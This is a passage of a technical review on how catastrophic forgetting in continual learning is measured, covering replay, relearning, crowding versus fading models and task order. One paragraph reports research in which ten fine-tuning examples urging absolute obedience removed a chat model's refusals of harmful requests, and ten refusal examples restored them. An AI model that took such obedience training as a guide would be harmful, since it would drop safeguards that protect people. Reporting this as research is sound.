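Replay methods fall between this program and an ordinary network. The ones that Javed and White combined with OML kept 200 images. A sequence of 50 characters has 750 training images, so a full memory would hold about 27% of the images in the re-test. The network does not use the memory when it labels an image, but it has been trained on the stored images more often and more recently than on the rest. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that adding the loss on stored examples to the training objective makes a network overfit them. Their method uses the stored examples only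 to check that a step on new data does not increase the loss on old tasks.

Javed and White scored their replay methods on held-out images, which avoids the problem. Another solution would be to exclude stored images from the re-test, along with any that the learner replayed and later discarded.

*Defining Benchmarks for Continual Few-Shot Learning* (Antoniou, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2020) limits what a learner can store. The learner receives one small set of labelled images at a time, and the benchmark deletes each set before supplying the next. The final test uses new images of the same classes. The learner can't look at the training images again, but it may keep a memory bank of whatever it extracted from them, so some kinds of lookup are still possible.

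### Recognising one particular image

A network can also pass the re-test without remembering the images in it. If it has learned a character from 14 drawings, it will probably label the fifteenth correctly whether or not it has seen that drawing before. The re-test therefore measures how well the network remembers the class, and a high score is weak evidence that it remembers anything about individual examples.

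*Expanding continual few-shot learning benchmarks to include recognition of specific instances* (Kowadlo, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) extends the benchmark of Antoniou and colleagues with an instance test, which measures whether a learner can recognize individual examples. The learner sees 20 images of a single class, such as 20 drawings of one character, each with its own label. It then sees the same images again and has to identify each one by its label, which it can't do by recognizing the class because all 20 images belong to it.

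The table gives results for Omniglot and for small photographs, with the 20 images arriving either in two sets of ten or one by one. Guessing would give 5% accuracy.

| Method | Omniglot, sets of ten | Omniglot, one by one | Photographs, sets of ten | Photographs, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a pre-trained network | 40.4% | 43.9% | 44.3% | 6.7% |
| The same, with replay | 96.4% | 79.5% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
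| Prototypical networks | 92.4% | 91.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Plain fine-tuning retained almost nothing about any individual image when photographs arrived one by one. This did not happen with Omniglot, so the way images arrive matters more for some kinds of images than for others.

Prototypical networks did best in most cases, but they are close to a lookup table. A fixed network turns each image into a list of features, the test program saves the list, and each test image gets the label of the saved list most similar to its own. Kowadlo and colleagues note that these networks acquire no new knowledge during the test. They also covered parts of the test images with circles or replaced random pixels with noise to make plain matching harder. With heavy corruption, fine-tuning with replay often beat the prototypical networks. A sequence of 20 images is too short to measure the effect of length,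 which would require hundreds.

### Counting the trials needed to relearn

A person who has forgotten a list of words usually relearns it faster than they would learn a new one. Psychologists call this difference "savings", an idea that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments, published in 1885. The faster relearning implies that some memory of the list survived, even though the person could not recall it.

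In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2020) measured this in a neural network. They trained it on ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether the picture contains a red object, and introduced one question at a time. In each episode, half of the training examples were for the new question and the rest were split equally among the old ones. Training continued until the network answered every question with 95% accuracy on held-out pictures. They then counted how many training examples each question had needed.

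Accuracy on old questions fell below 95% when a new one was introduced, so the network did forget. But getting back to 95% took fewer examples than learning the question had, and the number fell with each retraining, roughly as a power law. The only exception was the first question, which took more examples to relearn when the second was introduced than it had taken to learn. This interference nearly disappeared when the first two questions concerned different properties, such as colour and shape.

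Because the old questions stayed in the training data, Davidson and Mozer ran a separate test of forgetting. They copied the network at the start of each episode and trained the copy on the new question alone. Accuracy on the old questions decayed more slowly the more often the network had been retrained on them.

Part of the speed of relearning may come from a general improvement at this kind of task, because the network also learned new questions faster and faster from the third one on. It is therefore fairer to compare relearning an old question with learning a new one introduced at the same point in the sequence than with the old question's first training.

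### Forgetting that brief retraining reverses

The toy network can fail every re-test on a class and still retain nearly everything it learned about that class. After the nine images of C, it mislabels both A and B. Training it on one more image of A raises A's weight on the shared ink feature and lowers C's from 1.35 to 0.88. An image of A now scores 2.40 for A and 0.40 for C, although a single image would also have taught A to an untrained network. An image of B now scores 1.26 for B and 0.88 for C, so the network recognises B again too. Because it has seen no new image of B, its knowledge of B must have survived the training on C.

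Zheng, Cai and colleagues used the same logic on a much larger scale in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was still nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for copies from the end. Retraining on one person's birthday cannot teach the model another's, so the model must still have stored most of the facts.

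Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model has kept its knowledge but lost its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the question. They found something similar in a chat model that refused all harmful requests in a standard test. After training on ten examples that encouraged absolute obedience, it refused none. Training on ten examples of refusals then restored the refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the results on invented people, because ten examples might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse from scratch.

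Researchers disagree about which layers need repair. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning the output layers alone as enough for recovery, whereas Zheng and colleagues trace much of the disruption to the lowest layers and recommend freezing them.

A model can sometimes partly recover old knowledge without seeing any old examples again. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's home towns, employers and other details from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed early, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly and permanently. Re-testing at the lowest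 point would have greatly overstated how much the model had lost.

The cause resembles the ink feature. All the facts share some structure, so training on the new people shifted the scores of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, the old facts returned without intervention when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts even with real products.

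Hidden knowledge does not last indefinitely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for a long time it could still interpret them in its input. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training, as random variation between batches gradually moved the weights. In a model trained on English and French and then on English alone, French output disappeared well within 100 steps. Early retraining restored it immediately, but retraining took much longer once the model's internal representation of French had decayed.

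Luo and colleagues also measured relearning times for the grammar, in a single training run. Between the fast loss and the slow one, the model relearned most levels of deleted rules much faster than an untrained network learned them. This advantage mostly disappeared after the slow loss. But relearning times started to rise well before the representations decayed, because continued training made the deleted rules less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch. Fast relearning is therefore good evidence that information has survived, but relearning can also be slow when the information is still there.

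The main Omniglot experiments kept the convolutional layers frozen, so any forgetting in OML and ANML happened in the later layers. A recovery test in the style of Zheng and colleagues could show how much of the forgotten knowledge was only hidden. It would retrain each network on a mixture of images from half of the old characters, then re-test it on the other half. The retraining would have to be brief because, in the toy network, training on one image of A brings B back, but training on enough further images of A would make the network misclassify B again, this time as A.

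## How to read a curve of accuracy against sequence length

Experiments on long sequences usually produce a curve with the number of classes on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Such a curve can be measured in two ways. Javed and White tested each learner repeatedly during a single sequence, on all the classes it had seen so far. Beaulieu and colleagues started a new sequence for each length and retuned the learning rate, so their results for 500 and 600 classes come from separate runs.

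Both kinds of curve normally slope downwards, for at least three reasons. A longer sequence gives the learner more classes to confuse with each other. It also brings more updates after the early classes, and each update can overwrite some of what the learner knew. A network also has a limited number of weights, which may be too few to represent all the classes.

The shortage of capacity is easiest to see in parameter isolation methods, which freeze the weights of each finished task. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) uses the term "capacity saturation" for the point at which too few free weights remain for new tasks. Its method, SPARC, divides the capacity equally among the tasks in advance, which requires knowing the number of tasks. *AdaHAT* (2026) uses sequences of 20 tasks to test how parameter isolation methods behave after the network has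 reached its capacity limit.

The right remedy depends on the cause, which the curve alone does not show. If the learner confuses similar classes, it needs features that separate them better. If learning new classes overwrites what the network already knows, that knowledge needs to be protected. If the network has too little room, it needs to be larger.

### Two models with the same curve

Two simple models make the problem concrete. Both are illustrations, and neither describes a real learner.

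In the crowding model, the learner forgets nothing. On any image, each wrong class has a chance of 0.001 of scoring higher than the right one. With n classes there are n − 1 rivals, and the right class must beat them all, so

accuracy = 0.999^(n−1)

In the fading model, the learner never confuses two classes that it remembers, but it forgets. Accuracy on a class is 100% just after training on it and falls by 1% of its current value with every later class. Averaged over all n classes,

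accuracy = (1 − 0.99^n) / (0.01n)

| Classes | Crowding model | Fading model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 90.6% | 63.4% |
| 600 | 54.9% | 16.6% |

The fading curve is steeper here, but only because of the rates chosen. One might still hope to recognise forgetting by the shape of the curve. That fails too, once the crowding model allows for the fact that some images are harder than others. Suppose a rival's chance of winning is no longer 0.001 for every image but varies evenly between 0 and 0.01. The right class then beats a single rival with some probability c between 0.99 and 1, and accuracy is the average of c^(n−1) over that range:

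accuracy = (1/0.01) × ∫ c^(n−1) dc, from 0.99 to 1 = (1 − 0.99^n) / (0.01n)

This is the fading formula. A learner that forgets nothing and one whose only fault is forgetting produce the same accuracy at every length, so you could not tell them apart even from a perfectly measured curve.

The calculation is a special case of a theorem that Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini proved in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017). Slavutsky and Benjamini put it in the form used here in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020). Expected accuracy with k classes is the average of C^(k−1), where C is the chance that the right class outscores one random wrong class on a given image. They note that the rate of decline varies with the classifier and the data.

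Replacing C with a single average can make the predicted accuracy badly wrong. In the uneven version of the crowding model, a rival wins 0.5% of the time on average. Applying that 0.5% to every image would predict an accuracy of 5.0% at 600 classes instead of 16.6%, because it ignores the easy images, which are still classified correctly with almost any number of rivals.

The theorem applies only if the classes are random draws from one population and the score for each class does not depend on the other classes or their training data. The second condition holds if a fixed network supplies the features and each image is assigned to the class whose average features are nearest. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini point out that it fails for multilayer networks in general. It also fails for a softmax output layer, because training on one class lowers the scores of the others.

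Real forgetting may not follow the fading model either. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that forgetting over many tasks approaches a ceiling roughly exponentially, and that sequences with similar forgetting after one new task can differ greatly in the long run. If half of the accuracy on each class were permanent and the other half faded by 1% with each new class, the average after 600 classes would be 58%, close to the 55% of the original crowding model, in which nothing fades.

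The two causes affect other measurements differently. The table compares the fading model with the uneven crowding model after 600 classes. The fading learner is assumed to keep everything when its data arrive shuffled, and to guess when it has forgotten.

| Measurement after 600 classes | Uneven crowding | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all classes | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Accuracy on the first class learned | 16.6% | 0.2% |
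| Accuracy on the last class learned | 16.6% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the shuffled control | 16.6% | 100% |
| First ten classes, with only those ten as possible answers | 95.6% | about 10% |

### Position profiles

A position profile plots the final accuracy on each class against the class's position in the training sequence. Crowding gives a flat profile, since a new class reduces accuracy on old and recent classes equally. Fading gives a profile that climbs steeply towards the end of the sequence.

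Beaulieu and colleagues plotted profiles for ANML and OML after 600 characters, using held-out images. ANML did significantly better than chance on 99.3% of the classes and OML on 79.7%, including early classes in both cases. ANML therefore did not do significantly better than chance on about four classes, and OML on about 120.

With 600 classes, chance is only 0.17%, so a class can pass this test with low accuracy. The two percentages therefore do not measure how much the profiles favour recent classes. For ANML, they do rule out anything like the fading model at a rate of 1%, because the first 100 classes would then have an average accuracy of 0.4%, which is too close to chance for a test of this size to detect.

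Javed and White's experiment with ten sine functions is a cleaner case because crowding could not affect the results. The network had to output a number rather than choose among classes, and its input included the identity of the function. Networks with ordinary pre-trained features, or with features trained directly for sparsity, were accurate on the tenth function but had large errors on the earlier ones. OML's errors on the earliest functions were only slightly larger than its errors on the others.

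A network that has run out of free weights, or that protects its old weights too strongly, will have the opposite profile, doing well on early classes and badly on late ones. *PASS++* (2024), for example, reports that SSRE, an earlier method with good average accuracy, scored only 44.3% on the last five classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 78.8% for the paper's own method.

A learner that forgets can still have a flat profile. It might lose half of its accuracy on the early classes and, by the end, learn new classes only half as well as it once did. These two faults would cancel out in the profile, but the diagonal of the accuracy matrix would reveal both.

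*Toward industrial use of continual learning* (2024) shows that mean accuracy can also hide large differences between classes, and proposes a measure based on the worst class instead. But with hundreds of classes and five test images of each, the worst class will often score zero by chance alone.

Once accuracy falls to zero, it can't show how much more a network has forgotten. If a network mislabels every image of the first 300 characters, its accuracy on them is zero whether it ranks the correct class second or last. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) therefore proposes tracking the rank of the correct class, which changes gradually where accuracy jumps or stays at an extreme.

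### The relative drop

Crowding affects a learner and its shuffled control about equally, so the gap between them is the cost of the order:

relative drop = (shuffled accuracy − sequential accuracy) / shuffled accuracy

In the crowding model the relative drop is zero at every length. In the fading model it is 4% at 10 classes, 37% at 100 and 83% at 600. Beaulieu and colleagues, who call the shuffled control an oracle, reported the drops below for held-out images after 600 characters. The last column gives the shuffled accuracy. For the two versions of OML, this follows from the other two figures.

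| Learner | Sequential accuracy | Relative drop | Shuffled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8% | 10% | 71% |
| OML, tuning one layer | 44.2% | 27.2% | about 61% |
| OML, tuning two layers | 18.2% | 70.3% | about 61% |
| Ordinary pre-training | about 1% or less | 99% | not given |
| Random starting weights | about 1% or less | 99% | not given |

The two OML rows are practically equal on shuffled data, so the 26-point gap between them on sequential data must come almost entirely from the order of the data. This comparison is safer than the one with ANML, because the bug in the OML code probably affected both OML versions.

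The size of the drop depends on the control. ANML's drop is 10% when the control makes one pass through the data and 15% when it makes 20. The 10% drop isolates the effect of order, while the 15% drop also includes the accuracy lost by seeing each image only once.

A weak control can make a poor learner look good. A network that learns nothing from either the sequential or the control data has a relative drop of zero. When sequential accuracy is close to guessing, the drop is about 99% whether the control scores 20% or 60%. The two 99% figures in the table therefore show that the plain learners lost nearly all their accuracy, but not how accurate they would have been without forgetting.

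The drop in accuracy from shuffled to sequential training can even be negative. In the experiment with 50 characters, Javed and White combined an ordinary pre-trained network with Meta-Experience Replay (MER), a method that rehearses stored images. This combination scored 54.9% in sequence, while the same network without replay scored 54.0% on shuffled data. With frozen pre-trained features the difference was larger, 62.8% against 54.3%. MER makes several updates for every new image and the shuffled control made only one, so the replay learner had more training. A fair control would make the same number of updates.

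Some papers use the name "relative drop", or a similar name, for a different quantity. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) defines a forgetting rate as the share of a task's accuracy that the learner loses between finishing that task and finishing the sequence. A fall from 40% to 30% is therefore a forgetting rate of 25%. This measure is sensible when the tasks do not compete, but in class-incremental learning it also includes crowding. In the original crowding model, accuracy on the first class falls from 100% to 54.9% over 600 classes, which gives a forgetting rate of 45% even though the learner has forgotten nothing.

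Even against a good control, the relative drop includes all the accuracy lost by training in sequence, not just the part lost to forgetting. Beaulieu and colleagues say they presume that forgetting is the main difference between the two conditions. That is plausible for ANML, which does not freeze more weights with each task. A method that freezes weights during the sequence has less capacity left for late classes. The shuffled control does not have this shortage, so the drop would count the resulting loss of accuracy as forgetting.

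### Dividing by the accuracy of an offline model

Another approach is to measure every method against one common standard. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network offline, with all the data available from the start, and divided the accuracies of the sequential learners by its accuracy. Their main score is

Ω_all = (1/(T − 1)) × sum over i from 2 to T of (α_all,i / α_ideal)

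Here T is the number of training sessions, α_all,i is the accuracy on all classes seen up to session i, and α_ideal is the offline network's accuracy on the first session's classes. A second score, Ω_base, is calculated the same way but uses only the accuracy on the first session's classes. A third, Ω_new, is the average accuracy on each new session just after training on it, without dividing by α_ideal.

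In one experiment, the first session contained 100 bird species and each of the next 100 sessions added one more. The learners used features from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives four of the results.

| Learner | Ω_base | Ω_new | Ω_all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.031 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Fixed Expansion Layer, which uses sparse features | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.361 |
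| GeppNet, which stores and replays all training data | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.585 |

The three scores are best read together. Elastic weight consolidation had three times the Ω_all of the ordinary network but learned no new species. The ordinary network recognised every new species perfectly just after training on it, but later forgot almost all of them.

Dividing by offline accuracy makes results from different datasets easier to compare. The offline network reached 62.1% on the full set of birds but only 46.1% on a set of 100 sound classes, so an accuracy of 40% would be much closer to the offline result on the sounds than on the birds. However, the divisor stays the same when the number of classes doubles. In the crowding model, going from 100 classes to 200 lowers accuracy from 90.6% to 81.9%, and Kemker and colleagues' score, Ω_all, would fall in proportion even without any forgetting. Ω_all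 also averages over the whole run, so a slow decline and an early collapse followed by stability can produce the same score.

The offline network is also not a true upper limit. GeppNet+STM, a variant with a short-term memory, had an Ω_base of 1.007 on the sounds, slightly above the supposed ideal of 1, perhaps because its design suits the data better. The same would happen if ANML were compared with the network with random starting weights. ANML reached 63.8% in sequence, while that network reached 61.8% after 20 shuffled passes. By that comparison, ANML would appear to have lost nothing, although its own control shows a loss of 10%.

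### Accuracy multiplied by length

A learner's accuracy can fall as the sequence grows even while the total amount it knows increases. Multiplying accuracy by the number of classes gives an estimate of that total. A learner that scores 90% on 10 classes and 50% on 100 has gone from 9 classes' worth of correct answers to 50. After 600 character classes, ANML retained about 383 classes' worth, OML with one trainable layer about 265, and OML with two about 109, compared with 426 for ANML trained on shuffled data.

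These totals don't show how accuracy is spread across classes. A total of 300 out of 600 could mean that the learner recognises every drawing in 300 classes and none in the rest, or half of the drawings in each class.

A learner that gets only its latest class right has an accuracy of 1/n after n classes, which is 10% for 10 classes, 2% for 50 and 0.17% for 600. This is a natural baseline for the low end of the curve. Multiplying accuracy by the number of classes gives the equivalent number of classes retained, which is always one for this learner. The network that Beaulieu and colleagues trained from random weights stayed close to the baseline, scoring under 3% at 50 classes, or the equivalent of less than one and a half classes. The pre-trained network scored under 3% at 400 classes, which is equivalent to fewer than 12.

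Accuracy can fall as 1/n over a sequence of n classes because the learner remembers only the latest class, because it learned only the first, or because it guesses at random. Plotting accuracy on each class against its position in the sequence distinguishes these cases. The plot has a single peak at the end if the learner remembers only the latest class, a single peak at the beginning if it learned only the first, and a flat line at 1/n if it guesses.

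*New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) uses random guessing to show a flaw in the usual measure of forgetting, the drop from a class's best earlier accuracy. Over five tasks of two classes each, a random guesser's accuracy falls from 50% to 10% because the number of possible answers grows. By the end, its average forgetting is 16 points, although it never learned anything. For the same reason, the 2020 survey *Class-incremental learning* does not use this measure as its main score.

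One correction is to multiply the accuracy at each stage by the number of classes seen so far and divide by the total number in the sequence. The result is the equivalent number of classes retained, as a share of the total. A rising line means the learner is still accumulating knowledge, and a flat line means accuracy is falling in inverse proportion to the number of classes seen.

The test used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with 200 classes split into 100 tasks of two. Raw accuracy fell for every method, and the curves looked much alike, but the rescaled curves differed. GDumb, which stores a balanced set of images and trains only on those, stopped improving after about 25 tasks, while ordinary replay kept improving until about task 65. The curve for plain training was flat and close to zero from the start.

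A plateau of this kind shows that gains and losses balance, but not why. The fading model levels off at 100 classes' worth because by then the learner forgets about as much with each new class as it gains. The uneven crowding model has the same curve, and so the same plateau, without forgetting. In the original crowding model, the total peaks at about 368 classes' worth when there are 1,000 classes, then declines. Beyond that peak, the learner would answer more images correctly in total if it had fewer classes to choose from.

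### Restricting the answers

The most direct way to remove crowding is to keep the set of classes fixed. In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) test the network on the classes of the first k tasks, let it choose only among those classes, and repeat the test as training continues. The number of possible answers stays the same for each k, so a fall in accuracy can't come from having more classes to choose from.

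The experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-100 in 10 or 20 tasks, with a few stored images per class for replay. It compared the usual forgetting measure with the restricted one. The figures are in percentage points.

| Stored images per class | 10 tasks, usual | 10 tasks, restricted | 20 tasks, usual | 20 tasks, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
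| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in this setting. But crowding cannot be the whole explanation. After ten tasks, the network reached 40.6% accuracy with 20 stored images per class and 66.8% with every old image stored, although it had to choose among 100 classes in both cases. The accuracy with 20 images per class is 39% lower in relative terms, even though the restricted test shows almost no forgetting.

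The missing accuracy consists largely of distinctions the network never learned. With few old images to compare, it had little chance to learn features that separate new classes from old ones. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a smaller part of the gap, and they attribute most of it to weaker features within each task, probably because the network could not use data from other tasks to improve them, as it can when all the data are available. A network cannot forget a distinction it never learned, so the restricted measure leaves these failures out, while the relative drop includes them.

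The restricted test can also miss forgetting. After nine images of C, the toy network labels every image of A and B as C. If A and B are the only permitted answers, it gets every image right, because training on C lowered both scores by the same amount. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues removed much of this bias towards recent classes by retraining the output layer on an equal number of stored images from every class. Learners that store no images, such as OML and ANML, cannot do this.

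Applying the restriction to the shuffled control as well would separate the two effects. On the first ten characters of a 600-class sequence, the sequential and shuffled networks might do equally well when only those ten answers are allowed, but the sequential network might do much worse when all 600 are allowed. That would mean it can still tell the ten apart but mistakes them for later classes. If it does worse even with ten answers, it has lost, or never learned, some of the differences between the ten. Both tests use scores the trained networks already produce, so they require no further training.

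## Choices in designing a long sequence

A result such as "64% after 600 classes" is incomplete because it also depends on how many classes arrive at once, how many examples each one has, what order they come in, whether they return, and what the learner trained on before the sequence began. Researchers also have to decide how to tune the learner, when to test it, and what counts as an independent run.

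### Classes per step

When classes arrive one at a time instead of five at once, the learner can't compare them directly. Some methods, such as computing the loss only over the classes in the current batch, then stop working altogether.

In Javed and White's tests, the relative drop for OML features was 14% with 50 characters presented singly and 17% with 100 characters presented in groups of five. For ordinary pre-trained features, it was 61% and 74%. The number of characters changed along with the grouping, so the effect of grouping can't be isolated from these figures. Measuring it would require presenting the same 100 characters both singly and in groups of five.

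Grouping also changes what "length" means. In groups of ten, 600 classes make only 60 tasks.

### Examples per class and number of passes

Using 30 training images per Omniglot character instead of 15 would help the learner recognise new drawings, but it would also double the number of updates after the first class, giving the learner twice as many opportunities to forget that class. Comparisons between datasets should therefore report the number of updates as well as the number of classes.

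Having few examples per class also lowers the accuracy that any learner can reach, as the controls trained on shuffled Omniglot data showed when they overfitted. Beaulieu and colleagues contrast their test with MNIST, where networks have reached 99.77% accuracy, but with only ten classes and 6,000 images for each.

A single pass through a sequence is unambiguous, but "20 passes" can mean two things. The learner may go over each class 20 times before the next one arrives. This long uninterrupted run on one class can greatly increase forgetting, as it did in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit experiment. Or the learner may go through the whole sequence 20 times, in which case every class comes back 19 times.

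### Task labels

Besides giving or withholding the task label, researchers can reuse class labels across tasks. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan, 2026) restarts the class numbering from zero in each task, so the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, share ten labels. The learner isn't told which task an image belongs to, but it never has to distinguish two classes with the same number, and random guessing is right 10% of the time instead of 1%. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model sees two digits at a time and has to keep adjusting how it classifies digits as odd or even.

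These scores are not comparable with class-incremental ones, even when both papers report withholding the task label. It helps to state how many answers the learner can choose from.

### What the learner saw beforehand

Earlier training affects the final accuracy and can also change how useful a remedy for forgetting appears. Javed and White added a simple replay method with 200 stored images to three differently prepared networks and trained each on 50 characters in sequence.

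| Preparation | Without replay | With replay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training, every layer free to learn | 4.6% | 52.6% | 48 points |
| Ordinary pre-trained features, frozen | 21.2% | 36.7% | 16 points |
| OML features, frozen | 64.7% | 68.2% | 3 points |

Replay appears essential in the first row but almost unnecessary in the last. Researchers should therefore report which classes and how many images the learner was trained on beforehand, and whether those classes included any test classes. This overlap can be hard to check for networks pre-trained on huge image collections.

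### Class order

Nag and colleagues trained four continual-learning methods on 50 random task orders in each of four domains: images, text, graphs and sine waves. The final results varied by 2% to 22%, depending on the method and domain. Swapping just the first two of five MNIST tasks changed one method's final average from 94.0% to 91.6%.

The larger figures probably overstate the effect on average accuracy. The 50-order experiment plots the results for each task separately, and a forgetful learner does well on a task when it comes last and badly when it comes first. Each task's results therefore vary with the order even if the average over all tasks never changes. Some of the paper's standard deviations may have the same problem. For elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100, it reports a mean of 12.5% and a standard deviation of 23.5 points, which is implausibly large for an average over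 ten tasks. Single-task accuracies would produce these figures if the latest task scored 83% and the other nine about 5%. The sequences also had only three to ten tasks.

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, used a problem small enough that they could test every class order instead of a sample. They split six classes into three pairs, which can arrive in 90 orders. On CIFAR-100 images, the final accuracy of elastic weight consolidation ranged from 12.5% to 39.0% across all the orders, but only from 26.2% to 27.5% across the three orders researchers conventionally use. RanPAC, which builds on a pre-trained network, scored between 98.5% and 98.8% in every order.

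Lai and colleagues recommend testing one easy order, one hard order and one random order. Hard orders put similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, and easy orders put them in different tasks. Testing these three orders gave the exact worst case for elastic weight consolidation but an inexact best case of 28.2%. When each task contains only one class, orders can differ only in how similar neighbouring classes are.

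They also calculate that estimating average accuracy to within ten points, with 95% confidence, would take about 20,000 random orders of 100 classes. This is far too many, because their bound grows unnecessarily with the number of possible orders. The standard Hoeffding inequality gives 185 however many orders are possible, and fewer are enough when accuracy varies little between orders. This matters for long sequences, since 600 classes have about 10^1408 possible orders. Random sampling can estimate the average well, but it will probably miss the best and worst orders.

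Differences in results between task orders also partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, separated this variation from the effect of order for systems that predict where road users will go. They ran four algorithms three times on each of the 24 possible orders of four road layouts (288 runs). Order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on each task just after training on it. At least 90% of this effect came from which layout came first.

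When the urban-merging task came first, predictions after training on it were wrong by 21.5 metres on average, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for the other tasks in first place. The error was larger because urban merging had only 5,378 records, while each of the other tasks had at least 50,905. By the end of the sequence, the error on urban merging was about one metre wherever the task had come, so order hardly affected final performance on it.

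Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of the four algorithms exactly reversed between two task orders that differed only in their last two tasks. They traced the reversal to chance differences in the first stage, before the orders diverged. With one run per order, the reversal would have looked like an effect of order.

The first task also mattered in *PatchAdaNet* (2026), which taught networks five image datasets in four different orders. Average accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 66.6% for a convolutional network and from 52.1% to 67.6% for a vision transformer.

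These effects may be weaker over hundreds of classes, because easy and hard transitions partly average out and the first class contributes only 1/600 of the score. The Omniglot experiments can't confirm this, because Beaulieu and colleagues changed the set of characters each time they changed the order. The sets are nearly the same at 600 classes, where any two share at least 540 of the 660 characters, but at ten classes much of the variation could come from which characters were drawn.

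### Classes that return

In a standard class-incremental sequence, classes never reappear after the learner has moved on. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) argues that focusing on this case may hinder the development of more realistic learners, and proposes a benchmark in which classes repeat.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the idea that accuracy must fall as the sequence gets longer. Their framework, SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning), draws a few classes at random for each task, trains the network on them, and tests it on all the classes in the dataset. They used 500 tasks for three sets of small greyscale images, including MNIST, and 1,000 tasks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their main learner was gradient descent without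 stored examples or penalties. They removed momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and masked the outputs of classes absent from the current batch.

Over the first few tasks, the network seemed to forget everything, as usual. Over hundreds of tasks, its accuracy rose on every dataset, and on MNIST most versions of the learner came close to the accuracy of shuffled training. Versions with momentum or without masking could also improve, but they were more sensitive to the learning rate.

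With N classes and C in each task, a class returns every N/C tasks on average. For CIFAR-100 with five classes per task, that is every 20 tasks, or about 50 times in the whole run. The exact combination of classes rarely recurs. Some of the early rise in test accuracy occurs because the network is still being trained on some of the test classes for the first time. It has seen about 64% of the classes after 20 tasks and over 99% after 100, so any later gain must come from repeated training on the same classes.

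Accuracy depended heavily on how often a class returned. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, Lesort and colleagues made some classes appear far more often than others. The table shows accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

| How often the class appears | Narrowest network | Network 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 tasks | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| Once in 10 to 100 tasks | 15.4% | 32.0% |
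| Once in 100 to 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A character that appears once in a sequence of 600 belongs in the third row, where networks retain almost nothing. SCoLe's results are therefore consistent with the collapse of ordinary networks on Omniglot. They refute the broader belief that forgetting always prevents plain gradient descent from accumulating knowledge, and mathematical models of recurring tasks support the same conclusion.

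Lesort and colleagues also show where the accumulated knowledge may come from. They trained a network on five classes and then on unrelated tasks with scrambled pixels. Its accuracy on the five classes collapsed while it trained on the other tasks. But its accuracy after one pass of retraining on the five classes declined only slowly, and it tended to rise when the network retrained on them regularly. On CIFAR-10, more passes per task helped up to a point, beyond which the network forgot more than it learned.

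A sequence with returning classes can be a good test, but it measures something different than a test on Omniglot does. As the sequence gets longer, the learner gets more practice on a fixed set of classes, whereas each further step on Omniglot adds a class and gives no practice on the old ones.

### One run or a separate run for each length

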